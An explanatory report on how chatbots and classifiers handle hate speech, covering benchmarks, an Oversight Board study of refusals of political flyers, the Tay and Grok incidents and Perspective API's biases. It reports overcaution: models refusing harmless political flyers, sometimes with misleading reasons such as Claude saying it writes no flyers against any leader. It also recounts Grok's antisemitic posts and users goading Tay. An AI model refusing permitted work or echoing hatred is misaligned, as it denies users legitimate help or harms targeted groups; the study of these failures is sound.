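Models also differ in how well they recognise hatred. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, ranked six models on this in January 2026. *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* (Swindle, 2026) reports that Claude scored highest, with 80, and xAI's Grok came last. The index also covers anti-Zionism. People dispute whether and when anti-Zionism is hateful, so part of the ranking may reflect agreement with the League on a political question.

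### Users who bring a grievance

In all these tests, somebody asks the model for bad content or shows it some. But a user may instead arrive angry without asking for any, and the chatbot may make things worse by agreeing. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 murder of 51 Muslim worshippers in New Zealand, built a benchmark called Elevate for this problem and tested 11 chatbots on it.

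Mackenzie Rice of the foundation told Jankowicz (2026, *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*) that Elevate has two kinds of scenario. In "exploration" scenarios, the user seeks information, and the chatbot must notice risks that call for a refusal or a partial answer. In "expression" scenarios, the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot must avoid escalating it. At a minimum, a chatbot should not endorse an extremist idea or bring one up itself.

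Windeler and Rice's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, written while the benchmark was still in development, describes how it tests chatbots with simulated users. The team writes opening messages based on open-source research into extremism, and a panel that includes people who work with those leaving extremist movements checks that the messages are realistic. A program playing the user then holds a long conversation with the chatbot, because safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. Judges score the whole exchange against a rubric, with AI judges checked against expert judgement.

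Rice acknowledges that where to draw the line is a matter of opinion. Both the consultations and the human judges' scoring showed disagreement about what counts as harm this far from any planned attack. The foundation therefore fails a chatbot on a conversation when a majority of the judges do.

*Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), a separate study of chatbots and extremism by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, gives examples that show why such conversations need their own test. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, from the newsletter Tech and Social Cohesion, quotes two of them. Several exchanges into a conversation about migrant crime, Arya, a chatbot from the company Gab, recommended buying guns and forming "a patrol group of trusted White men". Nomi, a companion chatbot, gradually gave way to a user who blamed feminism for harming men, and after ten exchanges said, "I will no longer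 defend feminism." The problem lies in the exchanges that led to that sentence, since the sentence itself insults nobody and a hate speech detector would have no reason to flag it.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A chatbot that refused every request would never write hate speech, so researchers who test for harm also need to test for over-refusal. *XSTest* (2023), by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, is the best-known early test of this kind. It has 250 safe requests that a model should answer but might wrongly refuse, and 200 similar but unsafe requests that it should refuse. Some of the safe requests use violent words innocently, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a computer process. Others ask about historical atrocities, or about discrimination against groups that do not exist.

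When XSTest appeared, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the test's safe requests outright with its standard system prompt and 14% without it. Röttger and colleagues attributed the refusals to the model's reliance on particular words, the same weakness that leads hate speech detectors to flag harmless swearing.

Developers have since addressed this balance explicitly. Anthropic's constitution treats needless warnings, moralising and refusals over far-fetched harms as failures. In February 2025, OpenAI added a note to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) saying that its update to the spec reinforced the freedom to explore and debate "without arbitrary restrictions".

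*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, provides recent evidence on refusals by language models. The board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts and is paid for through a trust funded by Meta. The study looks at political criticism, which is generally not hate speech because it attacks leaders and institutions for what they do.

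### Flyers against presidents and kings

In March 2026 the board tested ten models from six companies. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising authority (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place it picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government in general.

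The researchers sent each model seven requests about each target. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support the government. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence and a limerick depicting or endorsing it. With five repetitions, there were 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 got a usable response. The researchers sent the requests in English from an address in Australia, mostly to computers in the United States. The board gave every model the same short system prompt and switched off the hosting companies' extra content filters.

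A flyer or limerick with no criticism in it counted as a refusal. The board sorted the responses with a language model that applies written criteria, the kind of tool platforms also use on posts. The model agreed with human reviewers on 97% of 390 test cases.

For the flyers and limericks, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The gap varied greatly from model to model:

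| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The board uses "Claude Sonnet 4" to mean Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model, refused often wherever the target was. It refused 47.5% of the time for Chile, Japan, the UK and the US combined, and 82.5% of the time for Taiwan.

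The refusals were frequent and sometimes misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against China's president, Xi Jinping. In one answer it said it could not make a protest flyer about Xi "or any other political leader", but it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro refused most requests for flyers against the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, usually citing laws against insulting the monarch, which do not bind a user in Australia.

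Other kinds of request did not show the same gap. The models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of places. They refused requests about violence 94% of the time for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones.

When the models gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive governments than against permissive ones. Caution seems to explain part of this. Of 232 answers advising against protest in restrictive places, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of 145 such answers for permissive places. Bias towards a government may explain some cases. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, gave a favourable answer every time it answered a question about China's leaders and institutions.

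These results have no simple relationship to those from the tests for harm. Gemini 3 Pro would argue for almost any extreme position in Kowal and colleagues' test, yet it balked at a flyer about the Thai king. Anthropic's models did well at refusing harmful requests but badly here. If each developer had simply made its models strict or lenient, Gemini 3 Pro should have done well on one of the two tests.

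### What could explain the gap

The board found a strong association between restrictive laws and refusals but says it cannot tell what causes it. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, it estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for places with restrictive laws. The uncertainty range is wide, from 2.75 to 27.1, partly because the board compared only ten places. The models' own explanations do not help much, since a model can produce a confident-sounding reason that had nothing to do with its answer.

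One possible explanation is the training data. Writing about the Thai monarchy is full of prosecutions and warnings, and a model may learn to associate criticism with trouble. The board suggests that weak associations like this might explain some of the differences between countries, while later training probably produces the more consistent behaviour. Developers may also have restricted certain topics on purpose, perhaps under pressure from governments.

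The pattern of refusals only loosely matches the laws. Turkey enforces its laws against insulting the president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against President Erdoğan. Taiwan protects political speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. A general tendency to refuse requests on topics related to China would explain Taiwan's refusal rate better than any law does.

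The wording of the flyer request may offer a more sympathetic explanation. The request said there was a protest in the country concerned, so a flyer against the Saudi government would be used in Saudi Arabia, where carrying it could lead to prison. A model trained to weigh physical danger to people might be less likely to help for that reason alone, and some of Claude Sonnet 4's refusals cited this danger. The limerick request mentioned no protest, and most models refused it less often. The board warns that demonstrators in Brisbane might struggle to get help with a flyer about China or Saudi Arabia, but its researchers did not test flyer requests for a protest there. Repeating the study with the same target governments but a protest in Australia would show how much of the gap is due to the danger to protesters.

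## Tay and Grok: chatbots that posted hatred in public

Microsoft's Tay, in March 2016, and xAI's Grok, in July 2025, posted hateful messages on Twitter (now X). Unlike replies in a private chat, these posts were visible to anyone, and any user could goad the bots into writing more. Microsoft took Tay down after about 16 hours, and the faulty Grok update ran for about as long.

### Tay learned from whoever wrote to it

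Microsoft built Tay to write like a 19-year-old woman and to get better at conversation with practice. According to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017), the bot used people's responses to refine its model of how to talk.

Users got Tay to post hatred both by dictating to it and by teaching it. To dictate, they used its "repeat after me" function, which Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes. If someone typed that phrase and then "Belgians are vermin", Tay's account would tweet the insult. Tay also learned from new messages as soon as they arrived, so if enough people wrote to it about Belgians in those terms, it could say something similar when a stranger asked about Brussels. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that within hours the account went from repeating users' words to generating racially charged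 tweets of its own.

Tay praised Hitler, and Ingram's *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016) records that it also denied the Holocaust and abused a game developer. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users, then apologised and took responsibility for not having foreseen it. The company did not explain what weakness those users had exploited, as the BBC's Lee noted in *Tay*, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the tweets repeated users' words and how many Tay had learned to write. Microsoft could have stopped the repetition by deleting one function, but learning from users was the point of the experiment. Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test on 30 March, and it tweeted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

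At the training layer, Tay had no check on what it learned, although such checks already existed. Pandorabots, a company that hosts chatbots, lets a bot remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor must approve anything before the bot uses it with everyone. Its chief executive told Quartz that organised trolls had tried several times to corrupt its best-known bot, Mitsuku, and failed. At the output layer, Tay had canned answers for some controversial topics but apparently nothing that checked its other tweets for hatred.

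### Zo and the forbidden topics

A few months later Microsoft quietly released a second chatbot, Zo, with the persona of a teenage girl. A writer for Quartz chatted with it for more than a year, until the summer of 2018, and found that certain words ended the conversation no matter what the rest of the message was about.

| Message to Zo | Zo's reply |
|---|---|
| The user sometimes gets bullied | Sympathy, and a question about what happened |
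| The user sometimes gets bullied for being Muslim | No interest in chatting about religion |
| The user has church on Sunday | A casual "sure" |
| A song played at the user's bar mitzvah | A condescending brush-off |

This is over-blocking, in which a safeguard suppresses speech it was never meant to cover, and here it hurt the people Tay had insulted. A Muslim girl who told Zo about being bullied got a worse answer than if she had hidden her religion. Microsoft declined to explain why "bar mitzvah" set Zo off, but a word list seems to have triggered the replies. Quartz gives the examples "We're all Jews here" and "They're all Jews here". Only the second sounds like a threat, but a filter that reacts to the word "Jews" treats them alike.

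The filter also let hatred through. Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits* reports that BuzzFeed News got Zo to call the Qur'an "very violent" in 2017, although Microsoft had programmed the bot to avoid religion. Zo's output filter, a safeguard Tay lacked, could not take context into account.

### Grok and "white genocide"

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On X, users tag Grok's account in a post, often to ask whether something is true, and it replies in public.

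On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 in the morning Pacific time, someone at xAI changed the system prompt for these replies to require a particular answer on a political topic. For several hours, Grok answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim about the killing of white farmers. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked Grok to confirm a pitcher's salary and got an explanation of the genocide claim instead.

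The company called the change unauthorised. It began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised measures to stop employees from altering them without review. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a similar failure three months earlier, when an employee told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In both cases, one person could edit the system prompt, and so change what Grok told millions of users, without anyone else's approval.

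### What happened in July 2025

The July failure began with instructions xAI had deliberately added. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. The times below come from xAI's statement, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), and from reports by Czopek and National Public Radio, the latter published by Michigan Public as *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

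| Date (Pacific time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| 6 July | The public system prompt now tells Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims |
| 7 July, about 11 pm | xAI updates other code behind the X account, which brings back a set of obsolete instructions |
| 8 July | Grok posts antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler |
| 8 July, about 3 pm | The update stops after 16 hours; xAI also deletes the line about politically incorrect claims |
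| 9 July | Musk says Grok was "too compliant to user prompts"; xAI releases a new model, Grok 4 |
| 11–12 July | xAI apologises, blames the obsolete instructions and turns public replies back on |

The best-known exchange began with an account under the name Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll, that had celebrated the deaths of children in a Texas flood. Grok claimed to recognise the account's owner in a screenshot of an unrelated video, then pointed to the surname and added "every damn time", a catchphrase that antisemites use about Jewish names. Another user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. When someone asked why, it recommended rounding people up and putting them in camps. In other posts it called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, and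 Turkey blocked some access to the bot.

### What the instructions did to a reply

In a line it had published, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were "well substantiated". In a companion line, it told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Together, the two lines push replies towards contested claims and lead Grok to give less weight to newspapers that might contradict them, though neither is an instruction to express hatred.

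xAI blamed three other lines. The company says it found them through ablations, which means removing parts of a system one at a time to see which removal makes the fault go away. To see how they work, suppose a post complains that Belgian teachers are ruining the local school, several people have replied that Belgians are vermin, and a user tags Grok for its opinion.

- The first line said Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". With this in the prompt, the fact that a reply insults Belgians counts for less as a reason against it.
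- The second told Grok to understand the post's tone, context and language, and then "Reflect that in your response". The reply picks up the contempt already in the thread.
- The third was "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the post had already said. A neutral summary breaks this instruction and a refusal is hardly engaging, so Grok has to add something new, such as a joke about Belgians or a proposal for getting rid of them.

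According to xAI, the lines led Grok to set aside its "core values" to give an engaging answer, and to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread. The Hitler exchange fits this account fairly well, since the user had already introduced the problem and the hostile tone before Grok proposed a remedy.

Evidence from outside the company also supports the part about tone. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected about 1.1 million tweets from threads involving Grok between March and early October 2025. They ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, which flagged 366 of them, or 0.09%. Three people read the flagged replies and found that Grok was rarely toxic unprompted. Usually a user had asked it to play a character, or had sworn at it and got swearing back. But the low rate doesn't show how Grok behaved on 8 July, because the classifier found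 no attacks on anyone's identity in the entire collection, even though it spans that day. Migliarini and colleagues warn that the worst replies may have disappeared before they could collect them.

### Whether the model was at fault

xAI blamed the prompt and not the language model underneath, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports. The timing favours this explanation, since the worst posts appeared within hours of the update. Grok's answers also moved quickly when xAI changed the prompt on other occasions. The New York Times put the same political questions to Grok under successive prompts, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July the updates had shifted more than half of the answers to the right. On abortion and discrimination, however, Grok still leaned left,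 so the prompt did not control everything.

Several researchers thought the prompt could not be the whole cause. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing of New York University said that a change in training was a more likely explanation than a line in the system prompt. A model can imitate the worst of the internet only if its pretraining included such text, and Messing would expect a company to suppress it during fine-tuning. He said relying on a system prompt for that would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". In a National Public Radio (NPR) story carried by Michigan Public, Patrick Hall of George Washington University similarly said that models learn from unfiltered online text and that the new instructions seem to have encouraged Grok to reproduce it.

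Messing gave that interview before xAI had revealed the three obsolete lines. He was judging the much milder published line about politically incorrect claims, so his doubts that the prompt was the trigger now carry less weight. His point about training still holds, because an instruction to match the tone of a thread cannot teach a model that antisemites say "every damn time" about Jewish surnames. By NPR's account, Grok itself drew attention to the surname, and when users asked what it meant, it said the name was Jewish and added a string of stereotypes. It must have got the association from its training or from other posts on X, and either way a well-trained model would not have used it.

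Grok is probably not the only model with antisemitic associations. An Israeli study by Michael Gilead and Gal Gutman found old antisemitic tropes across current AI systems. Jeffay (2026), in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*, reports that popular chatbots were more likely to associate Jews with privilege and dominance, and less likely to associate them with warmth. If most models carry such associations, Grok's fine-tuning is more likely to be what sets it apart. Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, cites a Business Insider investigation that found xAI told its human trainers to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in Grok's answers. This may have weakened Grok's resistance to a bad prompt. The engineer Sean Goedecke similarly argues that Musk wanted Grok to be more right-wing and that xAI overshot.

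xAI's claim therefore holds only in a narrow sense. The obsolete instructions probably set off the posts, but the model was able and willing to write them. How much of that came from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning remains unknown, because xAI publishes its prompts but not its training data. One way to find out more would be to give the same three lines to other companies' models and have them answer the same threads.

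Musk said Grok was too eager to please, which would explain its replies to users who baited it. Messing thought this explained some of the posts but not all of them, and some of the antisemitic replies were reportedly unprovoked.

Two other safeguards also failed in July. xAI had promised in May to review changes to the prompt, but these instructions came in through a change to other code, and the company evidently did not test the combined result before releasing it. There also seems to have been no effective output filter. xAI said on the evening of 8 July that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts", which suggests that it had not been doing so before. Messing said that he would have had a hate speech detector check the replies "at the very least". Even a crude detector should have stopped a post recommending Hitler, though it might well have missed "every damn time",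 which contains no slur.

### What xAI changed

xAI deleted the obsolete code, reorganised the system around it and published the new prompt. The line about politically incorrect claims came back in a stricter form, which asks for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". Keeping it is consistent with the company's view that this line was not the cause. The new prompt also tells Grok to avoid engaging with users who seem to be manipulating it. xAI did not describe the measures it had taken against hate speech, so nobody outside can check how good they are.

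When people asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web, found reports of the July incident and answered "MechaHitler". Tay had learned from its users' messages, whereas Grok 4 picked up the name from coverage of Grok's earlier posts. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and its remedy of 15 July, a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from what earlier versions had said. Grok 4 also tended to look up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the company conceded this needed "a fix to the underlying model".

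### How Grok compares with its rivals

ADL tested the models between August and October 2025, after these repairs, for the index that ranked Claude first and Grok last. *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 chats about anti-Jewish tropes, anti-Zionism and extremism. The researchers tested each subject in five formats, from survey questions to document summaries and images, for a total of 15 tests per model.

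Grok scored 21 out of 100, against 80 for Claude. Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the ‘Henry Ford’* reports that Grok did very well on survey questions about Jews and Zionism but scored zero on five of the 15 tests. Grok could evidently reject an antisemitic claim when asked about it directly, but often failed to when the claim was part of another task. The other models had a milder form of the same weakness, and all six did worst, on average, at summarising documents.

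The League gave credit on this index for recognising a harmful theory and arguing against it, so a model could score low without writing hatred. One task, according to JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*, was to summarise an article denying the Holocaust. An accurate summary without comment would do badly, although a historian might want one. Some failures were clearer, such as video scripts, written on a simple request, that blamed Jewish bankers for economic collapses. The ranking is also out of date, since xAI has replaced the version of Grok that the League tested, most recently with Grok 4.5 in July 2026. Grok's permissiveness also has an advantage, since Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and limerick that researchers asked for in the Oversight Board's test of political speech.

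In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the League's researchers collected 800 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to eight questions in English and Persian. All four chatbots were worse at rejecting antisemitism in Persian, as The Jerusalem Post's *ADL* reports. When asked whether Iran spreads antisemitism, they nearly always said yes in English but tended to be vague in Persian. Their Persian answers about whether American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", a Persian insult, mostly discussed political science and rarely mentioned antisemitism. Some of the other questions, such as whether Americans were dying for Israel, mix a trope with a real political dispute, so part of the gap depends on what the League counts as antisemitic.

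The sources for the answers were also uneven. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in English and none in Persian. Some of Grok's citations were to accounts on X, among them one run by a Star Trek fan and another whose owner seemed to be posing as Iran's Ayatollah.

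## Perspective API: scoring comments for toxicity, 2017 to 2026

Perspective API is a free online service that scores text for abuse. (An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another.) Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has offered it since 2017. Newspapers have used it to screen readers' comments, social scientists to measure abuse online, and AI companies to test their language models. Although this tool was freely available, Grok seems to have had no output filter when it praised Hitler in July 2025. Jigsaw will shut the service down on 31 December 2026.

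### From Gamergate to 500 million requests a day

Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign in video gaming. The staff concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations, and that human moderators could not read enough comments to prevent it. When Perspective launched in February 2017, The Christian Science Monitor's *Can Google AI spot and stop hate speech online?* (2017) noted that some people already criticised such efforts as censorship.

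By 2021, the service was handling 500 million requests a day. In a press release, Jigsaw (2021) reported its customers' results. The New York Times sorted comments by score for its moderators and opened about a third more articles to comments. Cofina, a Portuguese publisher, cut human moderation by 60%, and the gaming platform FACEIT saw 20% fewer toxic messages. These are the customers' own figures, and the release gives little detail on how the customers calculated them.

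Perspective only returns scores, and each site decides how to use them. Rieder and Skop note that Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation because such models always make some mistakes. Yet FACEIT, which the press release presented as a success, used the scores to warn or ban players and had a human moderator hear appeals.

### What the service reads and returns

A site sends Perspective a comment and gets back a number between 0 and 1 for each quality it asks about. The main quality is toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to make people leave a discussion. The others include insults, profanity, threats and "identity attack", which comes closest to hate speech. Jigsaw built another set of scores from 16 million comments that New York Times moderators had judged, including one for how likely the paper would be to reject a comment.

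If a reader writes "Belgian teachers are idiots" under a news article, Perspective receives only those four words, without the article, the earlier comments or anything about the author. A Belgian teacher teasing a colleague would therefore get the same score as a stranger who meant it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers used the service, reports that it scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit the documentation did not mention. It could therefore miss abuse at the end of a long comment.

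To train the toxicity model, Jigsaw paid crowdworkers to rate comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and other sources on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic". At least ten people rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it. Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label per comment, then trained a neural network to predict the labels. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version, a single model for many languages that reads text character by character. The tests of this model included disguised spellings and hateful emoji.

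The published definition describes a toxic comment as both rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues found that the raters' instructions allowed them to mark a comment as toxic for either reason. The link between rudeness and driving people away is also doubtful, since one experiment found that hiding toxic posts led people to spend less time on social media.

### Why a score of 0.7 has no fixed meaning

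Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores to behave like probabilities. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, cited this adjustment to defend treating a score as, roughly, the chance that a comment is toxic. But half the comments in the sample Jigsaw used were toxic, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. A score of 0.7 therefore means a 70% chance in a similar collection, and hardly any real site is half toxic.

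If a site's toxic and harmless comments otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's sample, the true chance follows from a standard formula:

Chance that the comment is toxic = (s × p) ÷ (s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − p))

Here s is the score and p is the share of the site's comments that are toxic.

| Score | Half of comments toxic | 10% toxic | 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 70% | 21% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 50% | 8% |
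| 0.95 | 95% | 68% | 16% |

On a site where 1% of comments are toxic, about 98 of every 100 comments that score 0.7 are harmless. A moderator can account for this by reading a sample of the site's comments at different scores and choosing a threshold that suits the site. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often used a fixed threshold such as 0.7 instead, frequently without reporting it.

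### Identity terms and the attempted remedy

Early versions of Jigsaw's models gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Jigsaw researchers Dixon, Li and colleagues investigated the problem in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). They studied a research model, not the live service, and had trained it on 127,820 Wikipedia comments.

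They found the cause in the training data, where the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. About a tenth of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the share was similar in the training data, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, so a model would make fewer mistakes in training by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

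To measure the bias, the researchers wrote template sentences, some harmless ("I am a … person, ask me anything") and some toxic ("I hate all …"). They filled the gaps with identity terms to make 77,000 test sentences. An unbiased model would make errors at the same rate for every term.

To correct this, the researchers added 4,620 harmless passages containing the worst-affected terms, taken from Wikipedia articles, to the training data. This was enough to bring the share of toxic texts for each term into line with the rest of the data. For comparison, they trained another model with 4,620 random passages instead.

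| Model | Spread of false positives across terms | Spread of false negatives across terms | Performance on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.1 | 36.7 | 0.960 |
| Random passages added | 77.7 | 36.9 | 0.957 |
| Chosen passages added | 52.9 | 30.7 | 0.959 |

The two spreads are the summed differences between each term's error rate and the overall rate, so lower is better. The last column gives the chance that a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one. The chosen passages cut the spread of false positives by 29% with almost no loss of performance. The random passages did not help, so the content of the added passages mattered, not just their quantity. Still, most of the unevenness remained. The method also depends on listing the right terms in advance. The researchers listed 51, including "Canadian" and "Mexican" but not "Belgian".

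Jigsaw later used this approach in Perspective. Lucy Vasserman, who led its engineering, said in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that the company added non-toxic uses of identity words and tested its models for this bias. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) introduced a large test set of real comments labelled for references to identity, a more realistic check than template sentences. But Hartmann and colleagues cite later studies in which Perspective still flagged LGBTQ+ content disproportionately.

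### African American English

Adding harmless uses of "gay" to the training data does not correct a bias that involves no identity word. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested Perspective on pairs of phrases with the same meaning. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% for toxicity, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of African American English understand as harmless, scored 95%.

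Their main results concern classifiers they trained themselves on two widely used collections of labelled tweets. They used a program to estimate each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. One classifier wrongly flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. The other wrongly flagged 26% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive.

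The evidence on Perspective itself is more mixed. In the two labelled collections, the correlations between African American English and Perspective's toxicity score were 0.31 and 0.45, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In random tweets from two other collections, the score's correlations with dialect and with users' self-reported race were only 0.06 and 0.04. One of the labelled collections began with a search for terms from a hate speech database, so it probably contained more of the words that raise Perspective's score. The average bias in everyday tweets was evidently small, but individual users can still have an ordinary phrase scored at 95%.

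Sap and colleagues also tested whether the bias starts with the labellers. They asked paid workers to judge 1,351 tweets, with five workers per tweet in each version of the task. Workers who saw only the text said 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when the researchers pointed out the dialect, and to 30.1% when they pointed out the author's likely race. About three-quarters of the workers were white. Perspective's raters had also judged comments without information about the author, so better instructions might have reduced the bias before training began.

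### The same insult in two languages

Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A site with a threshold of 0.7 would have blocked the English insult and published the Hindi one. The example is only one word, and Hindi was not among the six languages Jigsaw listed in its February 2021 press release. The gap may exist because the service did not yet cover Hindi, rather than because its Hindi model was badly trained.

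Perspective eventually covered 18 languages, but its scores were not comparable between them. Another study in the review found that it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A newspaper that used one threshold for editions in several languages would have unintentionally been stricter with its German readers.

### HateCheck's targeted tests

An overall accuracy figure can hide faults like these. If most posts with slurs in a test set are hateful, a program that merely reacts to slurs will do well on it. In 2021 Paul Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short sentences written to catch such shortcuts. The sentences fall into 29 groups, each of which tests one ability, and many of the harmless ones closely resemble hateful ones. These invented examples show the idea:

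| Ability tested | Hateful | Not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding negation | Belgians are vermin | No Belgian is vermin |
| Telling use from mention | Belgians are vermin | Calling Belgians "vermin" is disgraceful |
| Identifying the target | I hate Belgians | I hate Belgian beer |
| Reading disguised spelling | B3lgians are v3rmin | – |

Developers can use the results to see what to fix. If a detector passes the first column and fails the second, it is reacting to words like "vermin" and "hate" regardless of how the writer uses them. HateCheck found that existing detectors had this weakness. They had trouble with text that quoted hate to condemn it, and Perspective also over-flagged reclaimed slurs.

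A good result on HateCheck is less informative than a bad one because the test sentences are short and clear, and most of them are hateful. The HateDay study reported that Perspective reached 95.1% average precision on HateCheck's English set, but that its scores worked far less well on ordinary tweets.

### HateDay: a test on ordinary tweets

*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used 240,000 tweets from 21 September 2022. Tonneau's group later studied a larger set of tweets from the same day. The researchers drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where English dominates Twitter: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Three people from a group of 36 labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral.

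On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. The later study found an average of 0.29% across eight languages. Both sampled the same day, so the difference probably comes mostly from how people defined and labelled hate. HateDay counts attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin". European criminal law does not cover these attacks, which made up 66% of the hate in the German sample.

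The researchers then compared detectors by average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall. Across models and languages, it averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay.

Part of this drop occurs because hate is rare on a real platform. A program that ranked texts at random would score about 68% on HateCheck and less than 1% on HateDay. But 9.4% is the figure that matters to a moderator, who has to work with the mix of tweets that people actually post.

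The task was also harder because offensive tweets that were not hateful outnumbered hateful ones by between 2.5 and 19 to one, depending on the language or country. They made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Academic datasets also focus on different targets from those people actually attack, and include too little political hate in particular. Detectors did better where the datasets' targets matched the real ones (a correlation of 0.76), but the amount of labelled data made no significant difference. That comparison covers only 12 languages and countries, and some samples contained very few hateful tweets (Kenya's had 31).

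Perspective usually beat the open-source detectors that academics and others had built specifically for hate speech. The researchers used its "identity attack" score, and these are some of the average precision figures:

| HateDay sample | Perspective | Best open-source detector |
|---|---|---|
| English | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| French | 37.7% | 16.0% |
| German | 18.8% | 19.3% |
| Spanish | 34.1% | 11.6% |
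| Arabic | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| India | 42.9% | 7.8% |
| Nigeria | 8.6% | 30.9% |

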